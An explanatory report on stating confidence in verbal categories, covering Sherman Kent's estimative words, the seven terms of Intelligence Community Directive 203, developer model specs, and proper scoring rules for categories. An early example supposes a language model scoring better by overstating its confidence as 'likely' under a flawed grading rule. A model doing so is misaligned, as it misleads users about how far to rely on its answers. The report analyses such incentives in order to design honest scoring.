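# Reporting AI confidence in coarse categories: honest incentives and lost information

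## What does it mean to report confidence in categories?

A person or an AI system can report how confident they are that something is true as a number, such as 60%, or as a category, such as "likely". Intelligence analysts use such categories in their assessments, and doctors use them with patients. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often use them when a user asks how sure they are. Researchers call a word or phrase used this way a verbal probability.

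Suppose a language model assigns its answer to a question a 60% chance of being right, but its instructions permit only three reports, defined as "unlikely" (below 45%), "even chance" (45% to 55%) and "likely" (above 55%). The honest report is then "likely".

Whether a model scores best by reporting its confidence honestly depends on the grading rule. Suppose a grader gives one point for "likely" when the answer is right, one point for "unlikely" when it is wrong, and half a point for "even chance" either way. A model that is 60% confident scores best on average by saying "likely", which is the honest category. At 52% confidence, the honest category is "even chance", which scores 0.5, but "likely" scores 0.52 on average, so the model does better by overstating its confidence.

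Even with a better scheme, readers could still misinterpret the word. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 90% will rely far too much on an answer that the model truthfully called "likely" at 60% confidence. Categories also lose information even when the model is honest and the reader knows the ranges. Beliefs of 56% and 95% are both reported as "likely" on this scale, so a user who would act only above 80% cannot tell whether to act.

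These problems of incentives, interpretation and lost information are separate, and solving one can leave the others unsolved. For instance, shared definitions of the categories do not stop a reporter who benefits from overstating confidence.

### Beliefs, scores and calibration

The reporter's *belief*, p, is the probability the reporter privately gives to an event. In the example, p = 0.6. A *category scale* is a short ordered list of permitted reports, such as the model's three words, each standing for a range of probabilities. A *cut point* is a probability where one category ends and the next begins. The three-word scale has cut points at 0.45 and 0.55.

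A *score* is a payment or mark that depends on the report and on what then happens. The grader's scheme above is a score for words. For numbers, a natural score counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then gives 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. This rewards exaggeration. With p = 0.6, a reporter who states 0.6 expects a score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a reporter who states 1 expects 0.6.

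A *proper score* is a score whose expected value is highest when the reporter reports truthfully. Squaring the distance is enough to produce one. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, so a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Lower is better, and a paymaster would therefore pay 1 minus the Brier score. Its expected value for a reporter with belief p is

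p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term depends only on p, so the reporter can't change it. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the truth is the unique best report. At p = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, stating 0.7 gives 0.25, and stating certainty gives 0.40. Words can't be squared, so a score for categories has to assign points to each word directly, and the half-point scheme shows how easily that goes wrong.

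*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated model marks 100 answers "60%", about 60 are right. The test is looser for categories. If "likely" means 55% to 80%, a model passes whether 57 or 78 of its 100 "likely" answers are right. Calibration alone also does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who gives 50% to each of 100 events, half of which happen, is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished the events that happen from those that don't.

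### Sherman Kent's five categories

Discussions of agreed probability words usually start with an essay by Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) traced his interest to an estimate of March 1951, in which American policymakers read that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was jolted, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds.

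Kent then asked his fellow Board members what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the same sentence, but their answers ranged from 20-80 odds to 80-20 odds. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether, for five months, the Board had only seemed to agree.

People understood the Board's phrase differently, starting with those who wrote it, though no one had been dishonest. The sentence was also impossible to grade, because the phrase covered both 20% and 80%. No attack came in 1951, so a forecast of 20% would have earned a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 80% a score of 0.64.

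With Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, Kent set out to build a chart of words and odds. They began with eleven phrases that seemed to differ in strength and then attached numbers to them. Kent soon thought this foolish, for two reasons. The evidence rarely justified distinctions that fine, and even when it did, the reader would not recover them from the words. So the pair started again from the numbers and kept five steps:

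| Kent's phrase | Center | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The chart is less precise than it looks. Taken literally, "almost certainly not" stops at 12% and "probably not" starts at 20%, so no phrase covers a belief of 15%. There is another small gap between 60% and 63%. Kent counted "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", which the chart centers on 30%, but his own note to readers defined "unlikely" as about one chance in four. He had also noticed that an analyst who calls something "improbable" because its chance is 30% will probably sound more dismissive than intended, even though a 30% chance of something grave is large.

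Kent kept one word, "possible", off his odds scale. He reserved it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and to which the analyst could not assign odds. He allowed no adjective in front of it, which would have ruled out "serious possibility". The scoring theory does not cover such events, because it assumes that the reporter has a probability p to report.

Kent called the colleagues who resisted "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One of the poets accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The objection he found hardest to answer was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that those readers will miss a carefully chosen word. The next article in the journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, gave him both comfort and worry. It reported a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and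 some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Kent gave up on an official vocabulary, and the CIA's later introduction to his essay acknowledges that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

### The seven words of Directive 203

An official vocabulary came anyway, half a century later. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, first set common analytic standards in 2007 and revised them in January 2015. The revised text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), is better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It requires analysts who state a likelihood to use one of two parallel sets of terms:

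| Term | Parallel term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale has six cut points, at 5, 20, 45, 55, 80 and 95%, with no gaps between categories. The categories vary greatly in width. For example, "likely" covers 25 percentage points and "roughly even chance" only 10. Neighboring categories share an endpoint, so a belief of exactly 20% fits two terms. This overlap matters less than the missing coverage at the ends of the scale, which as printed has no term for a chance of one in a thousand. Calculations require a category for every belief, so from here on "almost no chance" covers 0 to 5% and "almost certain"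 covers 95 to 100%.

Kent's phrases and the directive's stand for different probabilities. His essay opens with a briefing officer who uses "almost certainly" for a judgment about an airfield that the evidence makes 90% likely. Under the directive, 90% is "very likely". A reader who learned one scale will misread a report written in the other, and nothing in the report will show the mismatch.

To prevent some of this confusion, the directive strongly encourages analysts not to mix terms from the two sets, and it requires any product that does mix them to carry a disclaimer that the terms mean the same. It also distinguishes likelihood from "confidence level", which describes the quantity and quality of the sources behind a judgment and the analysts' understanding of the topic. An analyst with excellent sources can have high confidence that an event has a roughly even chance of happening.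 Because the two are easily confused, ODNI forbids analysts from putting them in the same sentence. Research on language models mostly uses "confidence" to mean the probability itself, as this report does.

The directive has much less on incentives. It tells analysts not to avoid hard judgments to minimize the risk of being wrong, and it sets up regular reviews of finished products against its standards. But it has no rule for scoring the word an analyst chose against the outcome. An analyst who is 85% confident but writes "likely" to be safe breaks the standard, but no scoring rule penalizes the choice.

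Later technical amendments deal with annual training and the ombuds who hears complaints about analysis, but leave the seven ranges unchanged. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still includes Directive 203 in its archived version, under a notice that intelligence policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". That review does not seem to have produced a new scale so far.

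*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst's article in The Cipher Brief, proposes four categories in place of seven. It argues that the current scale makes analysts split hairs in steps of five percentage points. That overstates the problem, since the cut points fall on multiples of five but the five middle categories are 10 to 25 points wide. More tellingly, the analyst recalls that only "a tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the official framework. This is one person's recollection, but if it is typical, "likely" often has no agreed range behind it in American intelligence reports, despite the directive. The proposed scale would also define "possible" as 30% to 50%, though Kent hoped to avoid giving that word a numerical range.

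### Why use words at all?

People report confidence in categories partly because it is easier and partly out of custom. The same writer in The Cipher Brief points out that much of the best intelligence work happens in a quick email or phone call, where a calibrated gauge is a nuisance. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) start their study of language models by observing that people typically convey confidence with phrases such as "fairly confident" rather than figures.

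Another reason for using categories is to avoid false precision, the concern that led Kent to go from eleven steps to five. An analyst who writes "63%" seems to claim an ability to tell 63% from 60%, and may not have it. But an analyst can give a number as nothing more than a best estimate, and can attach a range to it. Fixed categories also have boundaries as sharp as any number's, since 54% and 56% get different words on the directive's scale. The argument also assumes that reporters cannot make distinctions finer than the categories, but records from forecasting tournaments suggest that good forecasters can.

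Kent also suspected a less respectable motive. He wrote that analysts facing a difficult estimate choose an expression that sounds definite but frees them of responsibility for the estimate. A word without an agreed range suits this purpose because no outcome can show that it was wrong. Fixed ranges remove that protection, which may be one reason writers dislike them.

Language models can express confidence in numbers as well as words. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), researchers trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to attach a confidence level to each answer, such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence", and the levels corresponded to well-calibrated probabilities. A level that a model writes out in this way, in words or digits, is usually called *verbalized confidence*, to distinguish it from a figure computed from the model's internal probabilities for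 the next piece of text.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies that build the models publish documents on how they should behave, but these discuss uncertainty only in general terms. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, described in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) as its formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose, alongside avoiding factual errors (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the level of instruction that developers and users can most easily override.

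The first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, went further and ranked the possible results. A confident right answer came first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. This ranking is not quite a score, because it doesn't specify how much better each result is than the next. It is therefore compatible with very different policies. A model should almost never hedge if a confident error is only slightly worse than a hedged one, but it should hedge at the smallest doubt if a confident error is a hundred times worse.

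Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. This means being honest about p, which demands more than hedging when in doubt. But unlike Directive 203, neither company's document ties particular words to particular probability ranges. A model that puts the probability at 60% can follow either document and write "probably", "likely" or "I think", leaving the reader to guess the odds, much as the Policy Planning Staff had to in 1951.

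## When does naming the true category earn the best expected score?

Once every word has a fixed range, a grader can assign points to each word and award them after the event. Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, worked out when a scoring rule can make the true answer the best one to give. A question or scale is called *elicitable* if such a rule exists. For events that either happen or don't, checking this takes only school algebra, provided the reporter wants the highest average score.

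### Each word is best on a single range

Suppose a word pays a points if the event happens and b points if it does not. A reporter with belief p who uses that word expects

pa + (1 − p)b

points. Plotted against p, this is a straight line that starts at b when p = 0 and ends at a when p = 1. Every word on the scale has its own line, and the reporter does best with the word whose line is highest at p.

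Each word's expected score, plotted against belief, is a straight line, and two different straight lines cross at most once. So if "likely" scores at least as well as "very likely" at both 56% and 79%, it also does so at every belief in between. The same holds against every other word, so the beliefs at which a word is best form a single interval. No table of points can make the same word best at 10% and at 90% but not at 50%, which rules out a category such as "fairly sure, one way or the other". Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, prove the corresponding result for questions with many possible outcomes.

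The lines also show why the half-point scheme for "unlikely", "even chance" and "likely" fails. The expected score is p for "likely", 1 − p for "unlikely" and always 0.5 for "even chance". All three lines meet at 50%, so "even chance" never beats both of the others. Raising the score for "even chance" from 0.5 to 0.55 fixes the scheme, because its line is then the highest of the three from 45% to 55%, which is exactly the range of the phrase. At 52%, for example, "even chance" earns 0.55 and "likely" averages 0.52.

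### Building a score from the cut points

A general recipe produces such repairs for any scale. Let the lowest word pay nothing either way, and treat each step up the scale as a side bet. Moving up past the cut point cⱼ adds wⱼ(1 − cⱼ) points if the event happens and subtracts wⱼcⱼ points if it does not, where wⱼ is a positive weight that the grader chooses. The expected gain from the step is

p·wⱼ(1 − cⱼ) − (1 − p)·wⱼcⱼ = wⱼ(p − cⱼ).

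This is positive exactly when p is above cⱼ. A reporter who wants the highest average score therefore takes every step whose cut point is below p and no others, which leads to the true category.

The argument works for any number of cut points, in any positions, with any positive weights, so every division of 0–100% into intervals is elicitable. The straight lines rule out all other categories, so truthful payments exist if and only if the categories are intervals. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*, use this result from Lambert and Shoham to help a university predict how many admitted students will enroll. They suggest asking each student whether their chance of accepting is high, medium or low, and rewarding the answer with a partial refund of the application fee.

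The recipe also produces every honest score for a given scale. The lines of two neighboring words must cross at the cut point between them, with the higher word scoring better above it, so the higher word's line minus the lower word's must be wⱼ(p − cⱼ) for some positive wⱼ. Beyond these weights, the grader can choose only the lowest word's score in each outcome. For example, a grader can add three points to every word's score for events that don't happen, because this raises every word's average score equally.

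Each side bet risks cⱼ to win 1 − cⱼ, so the stakes match the odds at the cut point. If each step up the Directive 203 scale earns one extra point when the event happens, the matching deductions when it doesn't happen must be about 0.05, 0.25, 0.82, 1.22, 4 and 19 points. Moving from "very likely" to "almost certain" must lose 19 points if the event doesn't happen, because 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Penalties for wrong answers in AI tests follow the same arithmetic. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) proves a general version for stated probabilities. Any payoff for an event that happens, even one with jumps, can be part of a proper score as long as it never falls when the stated probability rises.

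### A score for the seven words

With every weight set to 1, the recipe gives these points for Directive 203:

| Term | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very unlikely | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| Unlikely | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.95 |
| Roughly even chance | 2.30 | −0.70 | 1.10 |
| Likely | 2.75 | −1.25 | 1.15 |
| Very likely | 2.95 | −2.05 | 0.95 |
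| Almost certain | 3.00 | −3.00 | 0.60 |

"Likely" lies above four cut points, so it earns 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.45 = 2.75 if the event happens and loses 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.25 if it does not. At p = 0.6, its average is 0.6 × 2.75 − 0.4 × 1.25 = 1.15, the highest in the table. "Roughly even chance" averages 1.10 and "very likely" 0.95.

The same recipe with a cut point at every probability gives the Brier score. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023) explain this using a penalty for each threshold θ. The penalty is 2θ if the forecast is above θ and the event does not happen, and 2(1 − θ) if the forecast is at or below θ and the event does happen. Under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted sum of these penalties, and equal weights give the Brier score. For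 example, if the forecast is q and the event does not happen, the forecast incurs the penalty 2θ at every threshold below q, and these penalties add up to q².

The weights determine which mistakes are penalized most, without changing the incentive to be honest. Loveday and his co-authors work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where forecasters adjust an automated system's thunderstorm probabilities by hand. In their comparison of day-ahead forecasts, the adjusted version did worse than the automated one at thresholds from 22% to 29% and at least as well elsewhere. The forecasters had regularly capped their probabilities just below 30%, which helped users who act only at 30% or more but hurt those with slightly lower thresholds. A score with its weight at 28% would therefore favor the automated forecasts, even though one with its weight at 40% would favor the adjusted ones. *Evaluating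 Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends *Murphy diagrams*, which plot the average penalty at every threshold, so that no weights have to be chosen. A forecaster whose curve is lower throughout does better under every proper score.

The Bureau also issues a thunderstorm outlook in three categories, with cut points at about 10% and 30%. Its top category is "thunderstorms likely", so Australian forecasters call a 35% chance of a storm "likely", though American intelligence analysts would call the same probability "unlikely". In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) developed a family of scores for ordered categories that keep to fixed probability thresholds like these. Many measures in use do not keep to fixed thresholds. The critical success index, for instance, divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings,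 misses and false alarms. Loveday and colleagues show that a forecaster who maximizes this index may have to issue forecasts against their own best judgment.

### The midpoint mistake

Converting each word to the midpoint of its range and applying the Brier score does not always reward naming the true category. Under this method, "likely" counts as 67.5% and "roughly even chance" as 50%. The Brier score is proper, but this makes honesty best only for a reporter who can state any probability. A reporter limited to seven numbers does best with the one nearest to p, even if p falls in another word's range, because the expected penalty grows with the squared distance from p.

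The nearest midpoint often belongs to the wrong word. The midpoints are 2.5, 12.5, 32.5, 50, 67.5, 87.5 and 97.5%, and the reporter switches words halfway between them. The effective cut points are therefore 7.5, 22.5, 41.25, 58.75, 77.5 and 92.5%, and not one of them matches the directive. Misreporting pays in six bands:

| Belief | True word | Word with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7.5% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |
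| 20–22.5% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 41.25–45% | Unlikely | Roughly even chance |
| 55–58.75% | Likely | Roughly even chance |
| 77.5–80% | Likely | Very likely |
| 92.5–95% | Very likely | Almost certain |

If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 17.5% of them fall in these bands. ODNI prints the outer ranges as 1–5% and 95–99%. Using the midpoints of those printed ranges moves the outermost cut points to 7.75% and 92.25%, which raises the share to 18%.

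The shortcut moves each cut point into the wider of its two neighboring categories, by a quarter of the difference in their widths. "Likely" is 15 points wider than "roughly even chance", so the cut point between them moves up by 3.75 points. For the shortcut to reward honest reporting at every probability, all the categories must be equally wide.

Choosing better numbers than the midpoints does not help. Suppose seven increasing numbers x₁ to x₇ put the effective cut points in the right places. Each cut point is halfway between two neighbors, so

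x₁ + x₂ = 0.10, x₂ + x₃ = 0.40, x₃ + x₄ = 0.90, x₄ + x₅ = 1.10,

with two more equations for the upper end. Since x₁ is smaller than x₂, the sum of 0.10 forces x₁ below 0.05. Working upward from x₁, the equations also give x₄ = 0.60 − x₁ and x₅ = 0.50 + x₁. For x₄ to be smaller than x₅, x₁ must be above 0.05. It can't be both, so no such numbers exist.

Naming the true category earns the best expected score if the rule keeps the midpoints and adds a fixed bonus for each word, equal to the square of half the category's width. For a category with midpoint m and half-width h, the part of the expected loss that depends on the report becomes (p − m)² − h². This is negative when p is inside the category and positive when p is outside it, so the true word always has the lowest loss. The bonus is 0.0156 for "likely" and 0.0025 for "roughly even chance", and the larger bonus offsets the wider category's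 disadvantage. The general theory for many outcomes also uses fixed bonuses of this kind.

### Ties and weak incentives

At a cut point, the two neighboring words always have the same expected score. A rule book can say that exactly 55% counts as "roughly even chance", but no score can make that answer strictly better than "likely" at 55%. Each word's expected score is a straight-line function of belief, so if "likely" is best at every belief just above 55%, it must be at least tied for best at 55%. Frongillo and Kash use this kind of argument to show that no score elicits a number rounded down to the nearest integer. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) therefore allows several correct answers in boundary cases. The shared endpoints in Directive 203 have the same effect, perhaps by accident.

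Weak incentives close to the cut points are a bigger practical problem. Naming the word on the wrong side of a cut point lowers the expected score by wⱼ times the distance from p to that cut point. In the table for the seven words, scores for an event that happens run from 0 to 3, and an analyst who believes 56% but writes "roughly even chance" loses 0.01 points on average. If the analyst expects less blame for the weaker phrase and values this at 0.05 points, they will write "roughly even chance" for every belief between 55% and 60%.

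Doubling all the weights would halve that band, but it would also double the stakes. The Brier score has the same problem, but worse. A reporter who believes 56% and states 55% loses only 0.0001. Large lies lower the score much more under either method. For example, a reporter who believes 60% scores 0.55 points less by saying "almost certain" than by saying "likely".

### Reporters who dislike risk

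So far we have assumed that the reporter cares only about the average score. Many people would accept a lower average for a safer payment, and this can make honest reporting no longer their best choice, even under a proper score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who is paid 100 times 1 minus the Brier score and believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, so a sufficiently cautious analyst will report 50% instead.

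Categories have the same weakness. If we add three points to each payment in the seven-word table that is made when the event doesn't happen, no payment is negative. "Roughly even chance" then pays 2.30 whatever happens, while "likely" pays 2.75 if the event happens and 1.75 if it doesn't. At a belief of 60%, the choice is between a certain 2.30 and a gamble that averages 2.35.

Suppose a reporter values a coin flip for one point the same as a sure 0.38 points, and their caution follows the exponential formula that Liu and Saona use. This reporter does best by answering "roughly even chance" for every belief from about 33% to 67%, instead of 45% to 55%. Without the extra three points, the category with a guaranteed payment is "almost no chance", so the reporter's answers shift downward and they would call a 60% chance "unlikely". A change in base payments can therefore move a cautious person's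 answer to a different category, even when it makes no difference to someone who cares only about averages.

A table of fixed payments can make honest reporting the best choice for everyone, however cautious, only if it has a single cut point at 50%. Liu and Saona prove that, apart from some freedom at reports of 0% and 100%, a score that stays proper at every degree of risk aversion must either ignore the report or pay a fixed higher amount when the side the reporter called more likely wins and a fixed lower amount otherwise. The second form works because both sides offer the same two payments and differ only in the chance of getting the higher one. Directive 203 has no cut point at 50%, so no such table can make honest reporting the best choice for every reporter across all seven words.

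If the grader knows how the reporter values money, the problem can be solved by making each payment worth its score to the reporter. Otherwise, the grader can pay in lottery tickets, with the score setting the chance of winning a fixed prize. A reporter who prefers a better chance of the prize should then maximize the average score. For example, with the shifted seven-word table divided by three, a reporter whose belief is 60% has a 78.3% chance of the prize by saying "likely", compared with 76.7% for "roughly even chance".

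Healy and Kagel list this method among the popular ones in laboratory experiments. They also list the multiple price list, in which people make a series of choices between betting on the event and taking a lottery with known odds. One version uses the six cut points between the seven words. The grader picks one cut point at random. If the reporter's word lies above it, the reporter wins the prize when the event happens. Otherwise, the reporter gets a lottery that wins the prize with a probability equal to the cut point. Each side bet again has an expected gain proportional to p − cⱼ, now measured in the probability of winning the prize.

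The evidence is mixed on whether people respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. Healy and Kagel associate unpaid questions with more noise and more default answers such as 50%, but they also cite a 2004 experiment in which the quadratic score did about as well as no incentive. They point out that a direct test requires knowing people's true beliefs, which the experimenter cannot observe.

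### Paying people to find out

A score can also affect whether a forecaster does research before answering. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) model a forecaster who starts with a publicly known estimate, the *prior*, and can make an effort to get evidence that moves it. They look for the proper score that most rewards this effort, measured by the difference between the expected score with research and without it. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise the grader could strengthen any incentive by scaling up the scores.

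For a single quantity, the best score is a two-way bet on whether the event is more likely or less likely than the prior, and nothing else in the report affects the score. With a prior of 50%, a correct bet scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a rule that *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) gives in full. With a prior of 20%, one version gives 1 for a correct bet on "more likely", 0.25 for a correct bet on "less likely", and 0 for a wrong bet. Someone who has learned nothing beyond the prior then scores 0.2 on average with either bet. The two-way bet is the cut-point score with one cut point, placed at the prior.

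The graph of the best expected score against belief shows why. For any proper score, this curve bends upward because it follows the highest of a set of straight lines. Suppose we replace it with two straight segments, one from each end of the graph to the point at the prior. The segments lie on or above the old curve, so the average score after research cannot fall, while the score without research stays the same. The new payments also stay within the limits. The curve therefore needs only one bend, at the prior.

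The difference can be large. The table shows what research adds to the expected score when the prior is 50% and the evidence is equally likely to move the belief up or down:

| Score, with payments from 0 to 1 | Belief moves to 25% or 75% | Belief moves to 45% or 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way bet at 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Three words, cut points at 45% and 55% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Seven words, equal weights | 0.067 | 0 |
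| 1 minus the Brier score | 0.0625 | 0.0025 |

For the larger movement, the bet gives four times as strong an incentive as the Brier score, and even the repaired three-word scheme gives one about three times as strong. Coarse scoring can therefore be an advantage, but only if the cut points are in the right place. Research that moves a belief from 50% to 55% earns nothing on either word scale, because the belief stays within "roughly even chance".

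The bet also requires the grader to know the prior. A grader who doesn't know it may reasonably prefer the Brier score, since Li and colleagues show that no fixed rule can improve on its worst-case incentive by more than a factor of 32. The result also depends on the kind of effort. Li and colleagues mention an earlier model in which the forecaster works to reduce the variance of a forecast, and there the quadratic score is best. Liu and Saona find that a bet around the prior remains optimal for risk-averse forecasters, though the payments change when the prior is not 50%.

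Li and colleagues had classroom peer review in mind, where a grader wants students to read each other's work carefully. When a student predicts the marks on several parts of an assignment, averaging a separate score for each prediction can badly weaken the incentive to read carefully. In many such cases, it is better to score only the prediction on which the student expects to do best.

A pure two-way bet gives a forecaster no reason to distinguish 60% from 95%, because every report on the same side of the prior earns the same score. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper score fixes this with almost no loss. The weights on the seven-word scale allow the same compromise. With weights of 0.9 at each of the 45% and 55% cut points and 0.05 at each of the other four, scores still fit between 0 and 1 and honest reporting still earns the best expected score. Research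 that moves the belief to 25% or 75% adds 0.18 to the expected score, compared with 0.067 under equal weights. However, analysts have less incentive to choose carefully among the outer words. An analyst who is 85% confident but writes "likely" loses only 0.0025 points on average, compared with 0.017 under equal weights.

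## Which categories cannot be elicited honestly?

For a yes/no event, any scale that divides 0–100% into unbroken ranges has a score that rewards honesty. A scale can fail if its ranges overlap or leave gaps, or if its labels describe something other than the probability. When a question has more than two possible outcomes, such as which of three candidates will win an election, a belief is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Some natural ways of sorting these lists into categories have no score that rewards honesty.

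### Categories that averaging breaks

A yes/no scale can't have a category such as "fairly sure, one way or the other", because a word that scores best at both 10% and 90% also scores best at 50%. With more outcomes, an answer that is best at two beliefs is also best at every mixture of them. The beliefs that share an answer must therefore form a *convex* set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Frongillo and Kash note that earlier researchers used this test to show that no score elicits a distribution's variance, a measure of its spread.

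The "fairly sure" category is easy to fix by having the reporter say which way they are sure. "Sure it will happen", "sure it won't" and "unsure" each cover a single range of probabilities. With three candidates, a grader can give 1 point for naming the winner and 0.8 points for "unsure", so the reporter will name a candidate only if that candidate's chance of winning is above 80%.

No score can elicit honest answers to "Which candidate is second most likely to win?" With three candidates A, B and C, A is second most likely to win when their respective probabilities are (0.4, 0.6, 0) or (0.4, 0, 0.6). The average of these two beliefs is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), where A is the favorite. Any score that makes "A" the best answer for both original beliefs also makes it the best answer for their average, where it is wrong.

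A grader can solve this problem by asking for a ranking of all three candidates and awarding 2 points if the candidate ranked first wins, 1 point if the candidate ranked second wins, and nothing otherwise. The expected score is twice the first candidate's probability plus the second's, which is highest when the candidates are ranked from most to least likely. The grader can then see which candidate is second. The original question fails because the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B have the same answer.

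### The power diagram theorem

Convexity is necessary but not sufficient. Lambert and Shoham showed that a question with finitely many answers is elicitable if and only if the sets of beliefs corresponding to the answers form a *power diagram*. Frongillo and Kash extended this result beyond probabilities.

With three outcomes, the possible beliefs fill a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one outcome, and the center gives all three the same chance. To draw a power diagram, choose a point s for each answer, called its *site*, and a number w, its allowance. A site may lie outside the triangle. An answer's cell contains every belief x at which

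‖x − s‖² − w

is at least as small as the same quantity for every other answer. The first term is the squared distance from x to the site. If all the allowances are equal, each belief simply belongs to the nearest site. Raising one answer's allowance pushes its borders outward, but they stay straight.

The seven words of Directive 203 are a one-dimensional example. Each word's site is the midpoint of its range, and its allowance is the square of half the range's width, which is the same bonus that repaired the midpoint method.

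The proof takes a few lines. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

‖x − s‖² − w = ‖x‖² − 2s·x + ‖s‖² − w,

where s·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The term ‖x‖² is the same for every answer, so the cell containing x belongs to the answer with the largest value of

2s·x + w − ‖s‖².

Every power diagram has a scoring rule that gives the right answer the highest expected score. For an answer whose site is s and weight is w, the grader can award twice the entry of s for the outcome that occurs, plus w − ‖s‖².

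Conversely, every score produces a power diagram. For each answer, let S be the list of its scores in each outcome, so that its expected score at belief x is S·x. If we place the answer's site at S/2 and set its allowance to ‖S/2‖², the expression above equals S·x. The answer's cell is therefore exactly the set of beliefs at which it has the highest expected score.

"Which candidate is most likely to win?" passes the test. Its sites can be the three corners of the triangle, with equal allowances, and awarding 1 point for a correct answer elicits an honest report.

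### Testing a scale by computer

A designer does not have to find the sites by hand. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, reduced the search to a linear program, a standard type of problem that ordinary software solves quickly. The designer describes each border between neighboring categories i and j as an inequality, a·x ≤ b, that holds on i's side. The program then looks for a site s and a number g for each category, and a factor λ for each border, such that

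λa = sⱼ − sᵢ, λb = gⱼ − gᵢ and λ ≥ 1.

If category i has the expected score sᵢ·x − gᵢ, these conditions make neighboring categories tie along their border and give each one the higher expected score on its own side. Requiring every λ to be at least 1 excludes the useless solution in which all categories receive the same score. Any working score can still meet this requirement, because the grader can multiply all its values by a constant large enough to bring every λ to at least 1. The program either finds a working score or proves that none exists.

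For a yes/no question, the designer can always find a scoring rule that rewards honest reporting. The categories form a chain, so the designer can start at the lowest word and pick any positive factor at each cut point. These factors are the weights that the grader was free to choose for the seven words.

With three or more outcomes, several borders between categories can meet at a point. Circling that point leads back to the starting category, so the differences in expected score from one category to the next must add up to zero. For the "most likely" question, this forces the three factors, one for each border, to be equal. The only honest score is then a fixed reward for a correct answer, apart from changing the size of the reward or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. Frongillo and Kash give a general version. The grader of a question with many outcomes may therefore have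 little freedom to penalize some mistakes more than others.

### Convex categories that still fail

Suppose a newspaper editor asks whether the incumbent has at least a 50% chance of winning and, if not, which of two challengers, B or C, is more likely to win. The possible answers are "incumbent", "B" and "C". The beliefs that fit each answer form a convex set, but no way of scoring the answers makes honesty the best strategy for every belief.

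To see why, we can write a belief as the probabilities that the incumbent, B and C win, in that order. The answers "incumbent" and "B" must have equal expected scores at (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), because both beliefs lie on the border between the two answers. Expected scores change at a constant rate along a straight line, so these answers tie wherever the incumbent has a 50% chance. By the same argument, so do "incumbent" and "C". All three answers therefore tie at (0.5, 0, 0.5), where a reporter is certain that B will lose but can still get the best available expected score by answering "B".

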